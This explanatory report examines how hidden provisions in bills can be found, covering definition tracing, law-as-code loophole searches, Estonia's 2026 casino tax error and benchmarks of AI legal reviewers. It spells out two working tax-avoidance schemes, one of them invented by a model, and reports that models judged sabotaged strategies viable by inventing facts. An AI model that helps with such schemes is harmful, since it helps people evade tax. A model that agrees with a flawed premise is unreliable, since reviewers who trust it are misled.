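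Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a long bill. In tests on single UK paragraphs, the detector wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the human-written ones as AI text. At that rate, a bill with 1,000 paragraphs and no AI text would get about 62 flags. The researchers could bring false alarms close to zero by accepting only high-confidence decisions, but this left about 18 percent of the UK texts from 2021 unclassified.

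Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of little use for finding hidden provisions. Aides now routinely draft with chatbots, so it would flag much honest work, and it would miss a clause that a lobbyist wrote by hand. A flag could be a reason to check citations and definitions more carefully, since models make mistakes with both, but it wouldn't show who instructed the model or what they asked for.

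### Why the source doesn't settle the purpose

Reporters for the newspapers' investigation interviewed 44 legislators who had sponsored or signed on to model bills. According to the Center for Public Integrity, most were open about where their ideas had come from. A legislator may use a model bill because it is well drafted, because another state has tried it, or because a group they agree with asked them to. Colleagues who vote on the bill may not know its source, as Kildee didn't know about Citigroup's role in the swaps bill, but this doesn't mean the sponsor hid it.

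Copied text can also have an effect that its readers miss. The National Press Foundation describes a model bill, written by the trade group Automotive Trade Association Executives, that lets used car dealers sell cars that are under a safety recall as long as they disclose the recall somewhere in the sales documents. By the time the Center for Public Integrity published its story, legislators had introduced versions in 11 states, and two states had adopted one.

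A member who skimmed such a bill could easily take it for a consumer protection measure, since it requires dealers to tell customers about recalls. Finding the trade group's model bill would give the member a good reason to look again. But to understand what the bill did, the member would also need to know what duties dealers had without it, and comparing it with other bills would not reveal that.

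Original text can be just as misleading. The tobacco credit of 1997 concerned one settlement between one industry and the states, so a search of earlier bills would probably have found nothing like it. Showing that Citigroup had supplied most of the swaps bill required a copy of the bank's recommendations, and lobbyists don't usually publish such documents. The lobbyist behind the generator bill might phone an aide and suggest the kilowatt range. The aide would then write the clause in their own words or ask a chatbot to do it, and software would have no earlier document to find.

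## Working out what a clause does in combination with other law

A reviewer who can't find out where a clause came from can still work out what it does by reading it together with the definitions, exceptions and other statutes it depends on. A change to any of them can alter the clause's effect, as the redefinition of "hospital" did in the generator bill.

### Tracing a definition to a duty

Suppose section 2 of a country's Passenger Transport Act defines an operator as "a person who carries passengers for payment". Section 30 requires every operator to pay a levy of 5 percent of its turnover. Operators have a combined turnover of 200 million a year, so the levy raises 10 million.

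A bill on vehicle safety then amends section 2 by inserting "holds a licence under section 14 and" after "a person who". Section 14 requires a licence only for vehicles with more than eight seats, but the bill's summary calls the change a clarification, and most members would probably assume that any firm carrying passengers needs a licence. Firms that use only cars, which account for 80 million of the turnover, are no longer operators. The levy now applies only to the licensed firms' turnover of 120 million, and raises 6 million. Software that marks changes to existing law would show the new words in section 2 but no change in section 30.

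A reviewer can find the missing 4 million by following the definition to every duty that depends on it.

| What the reviewer does | What it gives in the example |
|---|---|
| Write out the definition before and after the change | The new version adds a condition, a licence under section 14 |
| Find every provision that uses the term | Section 9 (passenger insurance), section 30 (the levy), section 41 (accident reports) and a Tourism Act that borrows the definition |
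| Put the new definition into each of those provisions | "A person who holds a licence under section 14 and carries passengers for payment shall pay a levy" |
| Follow the references inside the definition | Section 14 requires a licence only for vehicles with more than eight seats |
| List who has left or joined the group | Firms that only use cars have left, with a turnover of 80 million |
| Apply the rate to both versions of the group | 5 percent of 200 million is 10 million, and 5 percent of 120 million is 6 million |

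Reviewers can often spot the problem by writing out the levy section with the new definition in it, because the sentence then plainly limits the levy to licence holders. They are most likely to make a mistake when they search for uses of the term, since another act can borrow a definition without being mentioned in the bill. They may also stop too early and miss other effects. In the example, the car firms also escape the duty to insure their passengers, which could matter more to the public than the lost levy.

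A reviewer also has to check for existing exceptions. If section 52 already exempted very small firms from the levy, and most of the car firms were that small, the amendment would cost much less than 4 million. The reviewer also has to follow phrases such as "subject to section 52" and "notwithstanding any other law", which determine which rule prevails when two conflict.

The calculation assumes that firms carry on as before. Some licensed firms might replace their minibuses with cars to avoid the levy, and revenue could then be below 6 million.

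The trace can't show why someone inserted the words, but it does show who gains and roughly how much, so a member can ask the sponsor a precise question.

### How tax shelters engineer a result

Tax advisers do the same tracing in reverse. They start with the result a client wants and look for a combination of definitions and cross-references that produces it. Tax agencies have challenged the resulting tax shelters in court for decades, so these shelters are the best-documented examples of innocent-looking rules that combine to have a large effect.

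In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 US strategies of this kind. They took 29 from a public registry of "listed transactions" kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Four came from court decisions and one from an IRS news release. The other two relied on well-known flaws in how Congress worded the 2017 tax act.

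One of the 36 lets an American deduct a loss that a foreigner suffered. A foreign investor owns an asset with a basis (roughly, its cost for tax purposes) of $100 that is now worth only $20. The $80 loss would be valuable to an American taxpayer, T, who has income to deduct it from.

The investor contributes the asset to a trust, which takes over the $100 basis under section 1015(b) of the tax code. A later step gives T "a power exercisable solely by himself" to take the property or income of a subtrust. The tax code generally treats a person with such a power as the owner of the property. If the subtrust holds the asset and sells it for $20, T can report an $80 loss even though T never had $80 at stake. At a 30 percent tax rate, that loss saves T $24. The plan leaves the foreign investor with property rights worth $20, so the investor loses nothing by taking part.

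Each rule in the chain is unremarkable when read alone. The researchers also wrote a version that fails, in which the investor, rather than T, holds the power. The other steps are the same, but T no longer gets the deduction.

Many tax shelters survive because nobody examines them. Under US law, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy can often avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in the legal texts, a much lower standard than being right. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that many strategies meet this standard but would fail in court, and that taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit.

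When a case does reach court, the judge can look past the individual steps. Under the economic substance doctrine, US courts can refuse a tax benefit if the transaction hardly changes the taxpayer's position apart from their taxes, or if the taxpayer had no substantial purpose other than saving tax. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010. T would struggle to show a court that the trust provided anything besides a deduction.

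### Why a hidden provision is harder to undo

The economic substance doctrine gives much less protection against a hidden provision than against a tax shelter. A shelter's designer has to arrange artificial transactions to fit existing law, while someone who plants a provision changes the law so that ordinary transactions produce the result. In the levy example, the car firms can keep driving passengers and stop paying the levy without setting up trusts or subtrusts. A court asked to recover the money would find that the legislature had written a definition that excluded them from the levy.

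The tax agency can also challenge a shelter years later and recover the tax. But the car firms no longer owed the levy after the amendment, and when a legislature corrects a mistake, the correction usually applies only to the future.

Courts sometimes depart from a law's literal wording, as the US Supreme Court did with the Affordable Care Act in 2015. But they need evidence that the legislature meant something else, and whoever drafts a hidden provision can supply evidence that the legislature meant what the wording says by calling the provision a clarification in the bill's summary.

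Reviewing a bill is in one respect easier than the tax agency's search for unknown shelters, which requires imagining transactions that nobody has tried yet. A reviewer can take a fixed list of ordinary firms and people, apply the law to them with and without the bill, and see whose results differ.

### Law as code, and searching it for loopholes

A computer can make that comparison if someone first translates the law into a program. The levy takes two lines:

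operator(firm) is true if the firm carries passengers for payment and holds a licence

levy(firm) = 0.05 × turnover(firm) if operator(firm) is true, and 0 otherwise

Running these lines on all the firms gives a total of 6 million with the licence condition and 10 million without it. Nobody needs to suspect section 2 beforehand to find this difference.

In 1986 a group of computer scientists published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, and in 2021 Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for writing law as code. Translating a statute into code takes expert work because statutes leave a lot unsaid. For example, a programmer would have to decide whether a firm with a suspended licence still "holds" one, and might need to ask a lawyer. Translation can be useful in itself because it exposes ambiguities that ordinary reading misses, but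 it can also conceal a flaw. If the programmer assumed that all operators had licences, the amendment would change nothing in the code.

Once the law is in code, a program can look for ways to exploit it. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, predicted that AI would find "zero-day" loopholes, borrowing the computer security term for flaws that defenders don't yet know about. In papers from 2015 and 2016, Hemberg and colleagues at MIT had already simulated tax evasion schemes and audit policies adapting to each other, a process called co-evolution. A legislature faces a similar contest, because closing one loophole changes which scheme is worth trying next. Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that the approach can scale up, because translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes so much effort.

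In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a search of this kind for international company taxes. They wrote selected US, European, Dutch, Irish and Bermudan rules in Prolog, a programming language based on facts and conditions. In their simulation, an American parent company owns a technology patent and can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. It can set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer ownership of it. A company that licenses the patent to another can charge 90 percent of that company's revenue, which moves profit between countries.

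The program tries sequences of these moves and scores each one as u = p − φ, where p is the group's profit after tax and φ is the cost of setting up the companies. It chooses which sequences to extend partly by how short they are and partly by how well they score. The weight on shortness after t rounds is 1/(1 + 0.01t), which falls from 1 at the start to two-thirds by round 50, as the search shifts from exploring to refining.

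The most useful part of the method is the analysis after the search. Every plan that ends with sales in all four countries represents the same business, so a neutral tax system should leave them all with about the same profit. But when the program ranked the plans by profit, the curve fell in sharp steps, and the plans at each level used a similar legal structure. The researchers then counted which laws the plans at each level relied on. The most profitable ones depended on two Dutch provisions about low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. These provisions formed part of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a real scheme that companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

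The researchers had picked this scheme in advance and coded the laws it depends on, so the result shows that the method can recognise a loophole when given the relevant rules, not that it can find an unknown one in a whole tax code. But a reviewer can use the flat-curve test without Prolog. Under the amended transport law, a car firm and a minibus firm with turnovers of 10 million each do much the same business, yet one owes nothing and the other owes 500,000, a difference that needs to be explained.

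To reduce the work of translation, the system lets a user type a rule in English and has a language model turn it into code. One test rule, a deduction for holding companies based in Ireland but not managed from there, takes three short conditions to express. How often the models got it right depended on the model and on a setting that controls randomness, and at some settings they never did. Models write far better code now than in early 2025, but a lawyer would still have to check the result, since a single missing "not" would change which companies get the deduction.

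### How well language models apply statutes

Language models can also read the statute directly, without translating it into code. Researchers call this task statutory reasoning, and one of the standard tests is SARA, a set of 376 short tax cases. In 2023 OpenAI used a SARA case to demonstrate GPT-4, but GPT-4's answer was wrong, according to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). SARA's creators hoped to use statutory reasoning to build "Shelter Check", an AI system that would let Congress, the IRS and the courts find tax strategies before tax advisers do.

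By 2025, the best models did well on self-contained tests such as SARA, but results were mixed on tasks closer to legal practice. Self-contained tests are easier because they include the relevant sections, which a reviewer would have to find.

The 36 strategies that Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected are the test set for Shelter Check. Tax lawyers able to build such a set often charge more than $1,000 an hour, and each strategy took at least nine hours of expert work. In one test, the models received the legal texts, the facts and the steps of each strategy, and classified whether it was at least viable, meaning legally arguable. They did the same for a sabotaged version of each strategy, in which one altered step made it fail.

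| Model | Working strategies judged viable | Sabotaged strategies judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

A tax expert would have rejected all of the sabotaged versions. The models invented facts that would let a strategy succeed. The researchers had already reworded the altered steps to rule out many of these inventions, so the error rates would probably have been higher without the rewording.

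Because of this tendency to agree, the wording of a question about a bill can decide the answer. A model may answer yes when asked whether an amendment could exempt the car firms, and also when asked to confirm that operators still pay 5 percent. It is safer to describe a particular firm and ask the model to calculate what that firm owes under each version of the law.

The models were worse at inventing strategies than at accepting them. When the researchers blanked out one step of a strategy, the best results matched the original only slightly more than half the time. Two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also had to devise whole strategies from the facts, the goals and the relevant law. The expert gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 attempts and 7 of Claude's.

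One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which several parties invest in together. The fund holds a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer, T, owns 80 percent of the fund, and the straddle has a $100 loss on one side and a $100 gain on the other. The fund closes the losing side first, and T reports $80 of the loss. The other investors then put in more money, which reduces T's share to 20 percent. When the fund closes the winning side, T reports only $20 of the gain. The fund has made nothing, but T has a net loss of $60 to deduct. The strategy gets around Congress's restrictions on straddles by closing both sides in the same tax year. The other investors report a net gain of $60, so the plan works best if they pay little or no US tax.

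The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents for this strategy and found no mention of it. A tax agency could therefore use a model to suggest loopholes worth closing, but somebody would have to check the suggestions, and the models were poor at that. The models' rankings of the invented strategies had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and those available in late 2026 are much stronger.

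A tool that finds loopholes is equally useful to someone who wants to exploit them. The researchers published only five of their 36 strategies for this reason, and gave the full set to researchers at the IRS.

### Estonia's extra word

Estonia's online casinos paid no gambling tax for the first two months of 2026 because an amendment contained one word too many. Much of the coverage wrongly described a word as missing.

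In Estonia's *Gambling Tax Act* (Riigikogu, 2009), section 1 lists what the state taxes and section 6 sets the rates. Clause 5 of section 1 covers remote games of chance and games of skill, and counts the bets an operator receives minus the prizes it pays out. Clause 7 of section 6 normally gives a percentage of "the amount provided in clause 5", without mentioning any type of game. A reader has to follow that reference back to section 1 to know that online roulette is taxable.

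On 3 December 2025, Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a law to cut the tax on remote gambling in stages from 6 to 4 percent. The *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025) first makes 50 numbered changes to a different statute, the Gambling Act, and then sets the tax rates for 2027, 2028 and 2029. The 2026 rate appears after these in a separate passage, because a 2023 law had already scheduled a change for January 2026 and parliament had to amend that law instead. Clause 7 includes the additional word *osavusmängu* ("of the game of skill") only in the 2026 passage.

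| Period | Amount to which the rate applies | Tax on €1 million from online roulette |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All remote games, at 6% | €60,000 |
| January and February 2026 | Remote games of skill only, at 5.5% | Nothing |
| March to December 2026 | All remote games, at 5.5% | €55,000 |
| 2027, as enacted | All remote games, at 5% | €50,000 |
| 2028, as enacted | All remote games, at 4.5% | €45,000 |
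| 2029, as enacted | All remote games, at 4% | €40,000 |

The Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu juurde* (2026), the memorandum to the repair bill, explains that games of chance were still on the list of things the state taxes but no longer had a rate. In Estonia the rate clause shrank while the definition stayed the same, the reverse of the levy example.

Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the reform, said the word came from a Finance Ministry comment in September 2025. A correction in November removed it, but it reappeared in the version for the second reading, according to *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* from ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, who had opposed the bill, blamed parliament. He pointed out that the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval because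 it didn't come from the government.

Aivar Kokk, an opposition member of the Finance Committee, alerted ERR to the problem in January and said that it had already come up in committee. The committee's chair, Annely Akkermann, told ERR that "no one noticed it", although ministry lawyers, committee staff, members and the president had all read the bill. SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026) relays both accounts. If Kokk is right, the committee knew about the flaw but failed to make sure that the correction stayed in the text.

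Parliament had time to catch the error, because the second reading ended on 19 November. The expert Külli Taro pointed out in ERR's *Expert* that this left more than a week to finalise the text, when only technical corrections were possible. The parliament's administrative office dismissed a long-serving adviser over the error and comments she had made to a journalist. She admitted making a mistake but planned to challenge the dismissal in court. She had also said the process was too rushed for her to do her job properly. Taro noted that the error had got past several people.

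Tein introduced a repair bill on 14 January. Estonia normally leaves at least six months between passing a tax change and applying it, but according to the memorandum, correcting a mistake justified moving faster. The Riigikogu passed the *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026) on 10 February. It deletes the one word and took effect on 1 March.

The Finance Ministry estimated the lost revenue at about €2 million a month, or €4 million in total, and invited the operators to donate what they would have owed. By ERR's first count in February, eight of the 41 operators had donated about €497,000. ERR's *Estonia's online gambling tax cut fails to lure new operators* later reported donations of €815,000 for January and €1.12 million for February, together slightly less than half the estimated loss.

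The intended tax cuts, which everyone understood, may cost more. The ministry later estimated their cost at about €31 million. According to Daily Baltic's *Estonian gaming firms urge stability as parties debate tax cut* (2026), the Finance Committee has proposed cancelling the remaining cuts and keeping the rate at 5.5 percent, while Kokk's party, Isamaa, wants 7 percent.

Almost all the evidence suggests that the extra word was a drafting error. The clauses for later years were correct, a lawyer for one gambling operator wrote to the committee that parliament's intention was obvious, and the operators' association proposed the donations. But the text would have looked the same if someone had deliberately given casinos a two-month tax holiday. In any bill, a word that disappears in November and then returns would deserve investigation, starting with who edited each draft.

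After reading news of the mistake, Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, tested whether AI would have caught it. He gave Claude and Gemini the existing law and the amendment and asked whether there were any inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an interview with Ilves. The result is fairly impressive because he hadn't told them where to look. But he already knew that this amendment contained a serious mistake, and nobody measured how often the same question raises false alarms on other bills.

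Within a day, Ilves had used an AI coding tool to build Apsakaleidja, a website that checks every draft bill the Estonian parliament publishes. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, shared it on social media within two hours of its launch. Michal says in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had encouraged parliament to consider using AI to avoid errors, and that it could be "a smart and practical solution". Ilves built the website because of the casino error, although the article gives the impression that the website discovered it.

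Officials told Ilves that, inspired by the publicity, they had used the tool to find and correct mistakes in bills they were working on. He called it a rough beta and admitted that some of the problems it rates as high risk are "very pedantic". It also checks only the draft bill, without the law that the bill would change. The draft might have been enough to catch the casino error, because the clauses for 2026 and 2027 were in the same bill and only one of them had the extra word. But the tool could not detect the effect of the amendment to the transport law, because it would have only a few words about a licence and nothing to show that a levy depended on them.

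## How often AI reviewers find a planted flaw

Claude and Gemini's success with the Estonian error was a single case. Measuring how often an AI reviewer finds such flaws requires a set of laws with planted flaws, which takes lawyers a long time to prepare. Only one published study seems to have done this with legislation, and its best model found the flaw in 10 percent of attempts.

### Breaking a statute on purpose

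Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tried to measure the risk that an advanced AI could find flaws in laws already in force and use them to disrupt a government. Their main example is the Australian citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. When people worked out how that rule interacted with other countries' citizenship laws, the deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

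Nobody planted that flaw, but the researchers tested models on flaws that lawyers had planted, so their results also show how well AI can review a bill.

To make each puzzle, a volunteer lawyer chose a law in their own field, found a technical provision that the rest of the law depended on, and changed it so that the law no longer worked. The change had to look as if it served a sensible purpose. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to make. In one, the lawyer altered definitions in technical legislation. The new definitions still fitted the ordinary meaning of the words, but they excluded a range of conduct that the law should have prohibited. The licence condition in the transport example works in the same way. Sadler and Sherburn thought the change to the definitions would seem unremarkable even to lawyers who knew the scheme fairly well.

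The models acted as reviewers for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills. Each model received the original law and the altered version. It had to identify problems that would seriously impair the law, ignoring typing and formatting errors, and explain why they mattered. A judge model then compared the answer with the lawyer's explanation of the flaw.

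| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval | Successes, if there were nine puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00% | ±13.50 points | 9 of 90 |
| o3 | 6.67% | ±9.70 points | 6 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.19% | ±5.26 points | 14 of 270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.33% | ±3.50 points | 9 of 270 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.22% | ±3.35 points | 2 of 90 |
| o4-mini | 1.85% | ±2.78 points | 5 of 270 |

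Sadler and Sherburn do not state how many puzzles they used. Each model tried every puzzle 10 or 30 times, and nine is the smallest number of puzzles that could produce all six scores. With nine puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro could have scored 10 percent by solving one puzzle nine times out of ten and never solving the others, or by solving each puzzle once in ten tries.

The successes probably came mostly from a few puzzles. If all 90 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the interval would be about 6 points either way, but it is more than twice as wide. A reviewer like that would catch some kinds of flaw fairly often and nearly always miss the rest, so running it again on the same bill would help less than the average score implies.

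The models' ranking means very little, because all six intervals include zero and overlap so much that the test can't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better reviewer than o4-mini.

### Why the true rate could be higher or lower

Each puzzle had only one accepted answer, although real statutes contain other faults. A model reviewing the transport amendment might correctly point out that car firms would no longer have to insure their passengers. If the lawyer's answer was the lost levy, the judge might well mark the model wrong.

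Research on software suggests that this kind of scoring can miss many of the real flaws a reviewer finds. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), AI agents searched a December 2025 version of Windows for security flaws. The researchers had a list of 228 flaws that updates had fixed by September 2026, and the agents found only 58 of them in the main experiment. They also found 70 flaws that were not on the list and still affected the September version. The researchers could confirm these by crashing the computer. A lawyer has no equally quick way to confirm a loophole, and nobody has reported how many of the models' other criticisms of the altered statutes were sound.

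A reviewer who lists five genuine weaknesses but misses the planted one has still let it through. Accepting only one answer probably makes the models look worse at law than they are, but it's a reasonable way to measure whether they catch a particular clause. The exception is when a model identified the right clause but described a different consequence. That answer might have scored nothing, even though it could have been enough to make a human reviewer look again.

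The automated judge adds further uncertainty. Sadler and Sherburn compared its marks with those of human experts on 25 answers and found no disagreements. That is a good result, but a judge with an 11 percent error rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 25 right. The models' scores are between 2 and 10 percent, so even half that error rate could change them a great deal. The judge was o3, so it marked its own answers as well as the other models'.

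The study has no human baseline either. Sadler and Sherburn write that the models did much worse than human experts would be expected to, but no lawyer attempted the puzzles. The lawyer who planted a flaw knew where it was, but a colleague reading the altered law for the first time, with twenty other bills to read that week, might miss most of the flaws too. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a 10 percent detection rate is poor or respectable.

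In some ways, the test was easier than reviewing a real bill. The lawyers cut long statutes down to the sections a reader would need to find the flaw, which removed most of the searching. The models also had the original text beside the altered one, and an ordinary comparison program would have shown exactly which words had changed. The models still mostly failed, and if the judge marked them fairly, their difficulty was in working out the consequences of a change they could see.

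### Finding everything by flagging everything

Every statute in the test contained a planted flaw, so the test could not measure how often AI reviewers raise false alarms. Two experiments on other legal documents show why that rate matters.

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used language models to plant flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. The flaws included vague wording, missing terms, misused definitions and contradictory clauses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 5 percent on the altered statutes, reported a problem in more than 90 percent of the flawed contracts. However, on one of the two collections, only about half of the contracts it flagged had a planted flaw, and its overall accuracy was just under half. These figures imply that it also flagged about 95 percent of the contracts without a planted flaw, so it would have done no worse by flagging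 every contract.

The statute puzzles were harder to pass in this way because the model had to name the flaw and explain its effect. When a member asks a chatbot "Is there anything wrong with this bill?", the task is closer to the contract test.

False citations should be easier to check, since a cited case either exists or doesn't. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) put citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models on them. GPT-5, run as an agent that took about 15 steps per excerpt, found 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score was 55.0 percent, which implies that roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong. All five models struggled with the subtler errors, and the researchers note that AI systems without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. A reviewer looking for a hidden provision often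 has no source to check the text against.

Nobody has published both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for planted flaws in bills.

### Newer models and the benchmarks that disagree

Sadler and Sherburn tested models from April and May 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. No one appears to have published results for later models on the same puzzles, although Sadler and Sherburn kept their instructions to the models unpublished so that future tests would still be fair. The best available substitute is a set of tests of other legal work, on which models' scores range from about 20 to nearly 90 percent.

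Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) scores models on short questions, such as where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a model searches case law and the web to answer a question that a junior lawyer might research. The legal software company Harvey built a test in which a model reads a file of documents and produces finished work, such as a report on which contracts the sale of a company would affect. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* report results for Harvey's test.

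| Test | When an answer counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, October 2026 | It is correct | 88.56% |
| Legal Research Bench, November 2026 | It contains every required point | 55.77% |
| Harvey's test, November 2026 | It meets every criterion | 27.08% |
| Harvey's test, separate run | It meets every criterion and contains no serious invention | 20.8% |

Much of the gap comes from the scoring, under which a few small misses are enough to fail a long piece of work. Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.08 percent on Harvey's test but met 96.3 percent of the individual criteria. If its misses were spread at random, a model with that rate would meet every criterion on about 69 percent of tasks with ten criteria, but on only about 27 percent of tasks with 35. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, which scored 20.8 percent, met 94.4 percent of the criteria.

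Harvey chose this strict rule because its clients have to rely on the whole document. Vals AI gives a similar reason for using it in legal research, where a partly correct answer "may read as sound while omitting a critical point". A legislature that wants assurance that a bill contains nothing hidden should use the strict scores. If it only wants a good chance of catching any one clause, the rate for individual criteria is more relevant. Even that rate probably overstates that chance, because the criteria are points an expert expects a good answer to cover, whereas someone hiding a provision tries to put it where readers won't expect it.

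LegalBench is the least useful of these tests for predicting how well a model reviews a bill. The six models that did badly on the altered statutes, or close versions of those models, score between 79 and 84 percent on it. If a vendor advertises a LegalBench score near 90 percent for a drafting or review tool, that score is therefore almost no evidence that the tool can find hidden provisions.

Legal Research Bench comes closer, because some of its questions require a model to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or overlapping sets of rules. Across all the models tested, 20.7 percent of answers to those questions passed, compared with 28.4 percent overall, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. Tracing a definition through several acts also requires working out how rules interact.

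micro1 reports a similar weakness on its own test, LegalReasonBench, where the best model scored about 51 percent. Every model was better at spotting a legal issue than at identifying the governing law or applying it to the facts. Such a model might notice that the transport amendment changes who counts as an operator, and still get wrong which duties this affects. This would be useful to a lawyer who then did the tracing, but it might falsely reassure an aide who stopped at the model's answer.

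Scores on the same tests have also risen quickly. The February 2026 preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.67 percent on Legal Research Bench, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.77 percent in November. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model in May 2026 completed 7.1 percent of the tasks on Harvey's test, though this isn't strictly comparable with the later results because the tasks and scoring changed. Current models would very probably score above 10 percent on the altered statutes, but whether they would find 30 percent of the flaws or 90 percent is a guess. Rerunning the test would cost little, because it has only about nine puzzles and the original runs of six models cost less than $200 in total.

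### The Congressional Research Service's 3 percent

Few lawmakers will ask an AI reviewer to trace a definition. They are much more likely to ask a chatbot for a summary, and the best-known trial of AI bill summaries went badly.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's non-partisan research agency, writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov. The law requires it to summarise bills that reach the floor, and it produced 6,500 summaries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. Its twelve summary writers can't keep up, so thousands of bills get a summary late or not at all. In March 2024, the agency's interim director told a House subcommittee that he hoped AI could soon take over some of this work, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024).

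On 25 June 2026 his successor, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee that CRS had tried six AI products on about 1,000 bills and that its staff had reviewed 3,000 summaries. Fewer than 3 percent met the agency's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The committee members were "stunned", according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

The trial is older than the hearing date suggests. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* points out that Donfried's written testimony dated the tests to fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, and that CRS used the free versions of popular products. The models were therefore even older than those that failed on the altered statutes. The result is poor evidence about the paid tools a legislature could use in late 2026.

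A summary could fail review for poor organisation or a slanted tone as well as for errors, so the 97 percent failure rate doesn't show how many summaries were wrong. Donfried gave no breakdown of the failures, and she didn't say how many first drafts by human analysts would pass the same review. How badly the trial went depends on whether most of the rejected summaries misdescribed the bill or needed only light editing.

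One of Donfried's explanations also applies to newer models. She said that a summary has to explain both what a bill does and how it would change existing law. A model given only the bill can't explain the change when the text consists of instructions to strike words from another statute. *Summarizing Bills with Generative AI*, by Plural Policy, a company that sells legislative software, gives the example of a one-character change that raises a minimum wage from $12 to $15. The company says it found a combination of models and prompts that identified most of the changes, with a better understanding of the current statutes, but it doubted that the models could handle long omnibus bills. Newer models can read far more text at once, but someone still has to give them the right statutes.

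CRS has since turned to narrower uses. Donfried said AI could help identify which bills are heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarise those first. She advised members to come to the agency before using a chatbot because she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis for you" (Committee on House Administration, *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). The agency plans a new comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Legis1, a political news service, says it will take the whole fiscal year that began in October 2026.

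### What a summary leaves out

For hidden provisions, omissions in a summary matter more than errors, because a reader can check a false statement against the bill but can't tell from the summary that a clause is missing. Donfried's four standards don't include completeness, and they hardly could, since a summary of a 1,484-page bill has to leave out almost everything. A summary of the generator bill might read "provides grants to hospitals for backup generators". That would be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective, but a member who read it wouldn't learn about the 480 to 500 kilowatts.

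A summary can also hide a flaw by correcting it without saying so. A natural summary of Estonia's amendment would say that it cut the tax on remote gambling to 5.5 percent for 2026. Parliament intended that, but the actual rate for online roulette was zero. A model that infers what the drafter meant, which is usually helpful, would describe the intended law rather than the text as written.

Models may also describe the law as it was before a change. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI tools on Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions in two settled areas, but only 7 of 10 questions about a 2018 amendment and related developments. Perplexity got 6 of those 10 right and Meta AI got 5, and the wrong answers tended to follow the old rule. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate, but the same error would be a serious problem in a reviewer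 of bills, because someone who plants a clause in a familiar statute relies on readers assuming that the statute still says what they remember.

The sponsor's wording can also make a summary misleading. If the sponsor's notes call the licence condition in the transport bill a clarification, a model that reads those notes will probably repeat the word, and a different chatbot may do the same. The second summary is then not an independent check, because both rely on the sponsor's account.

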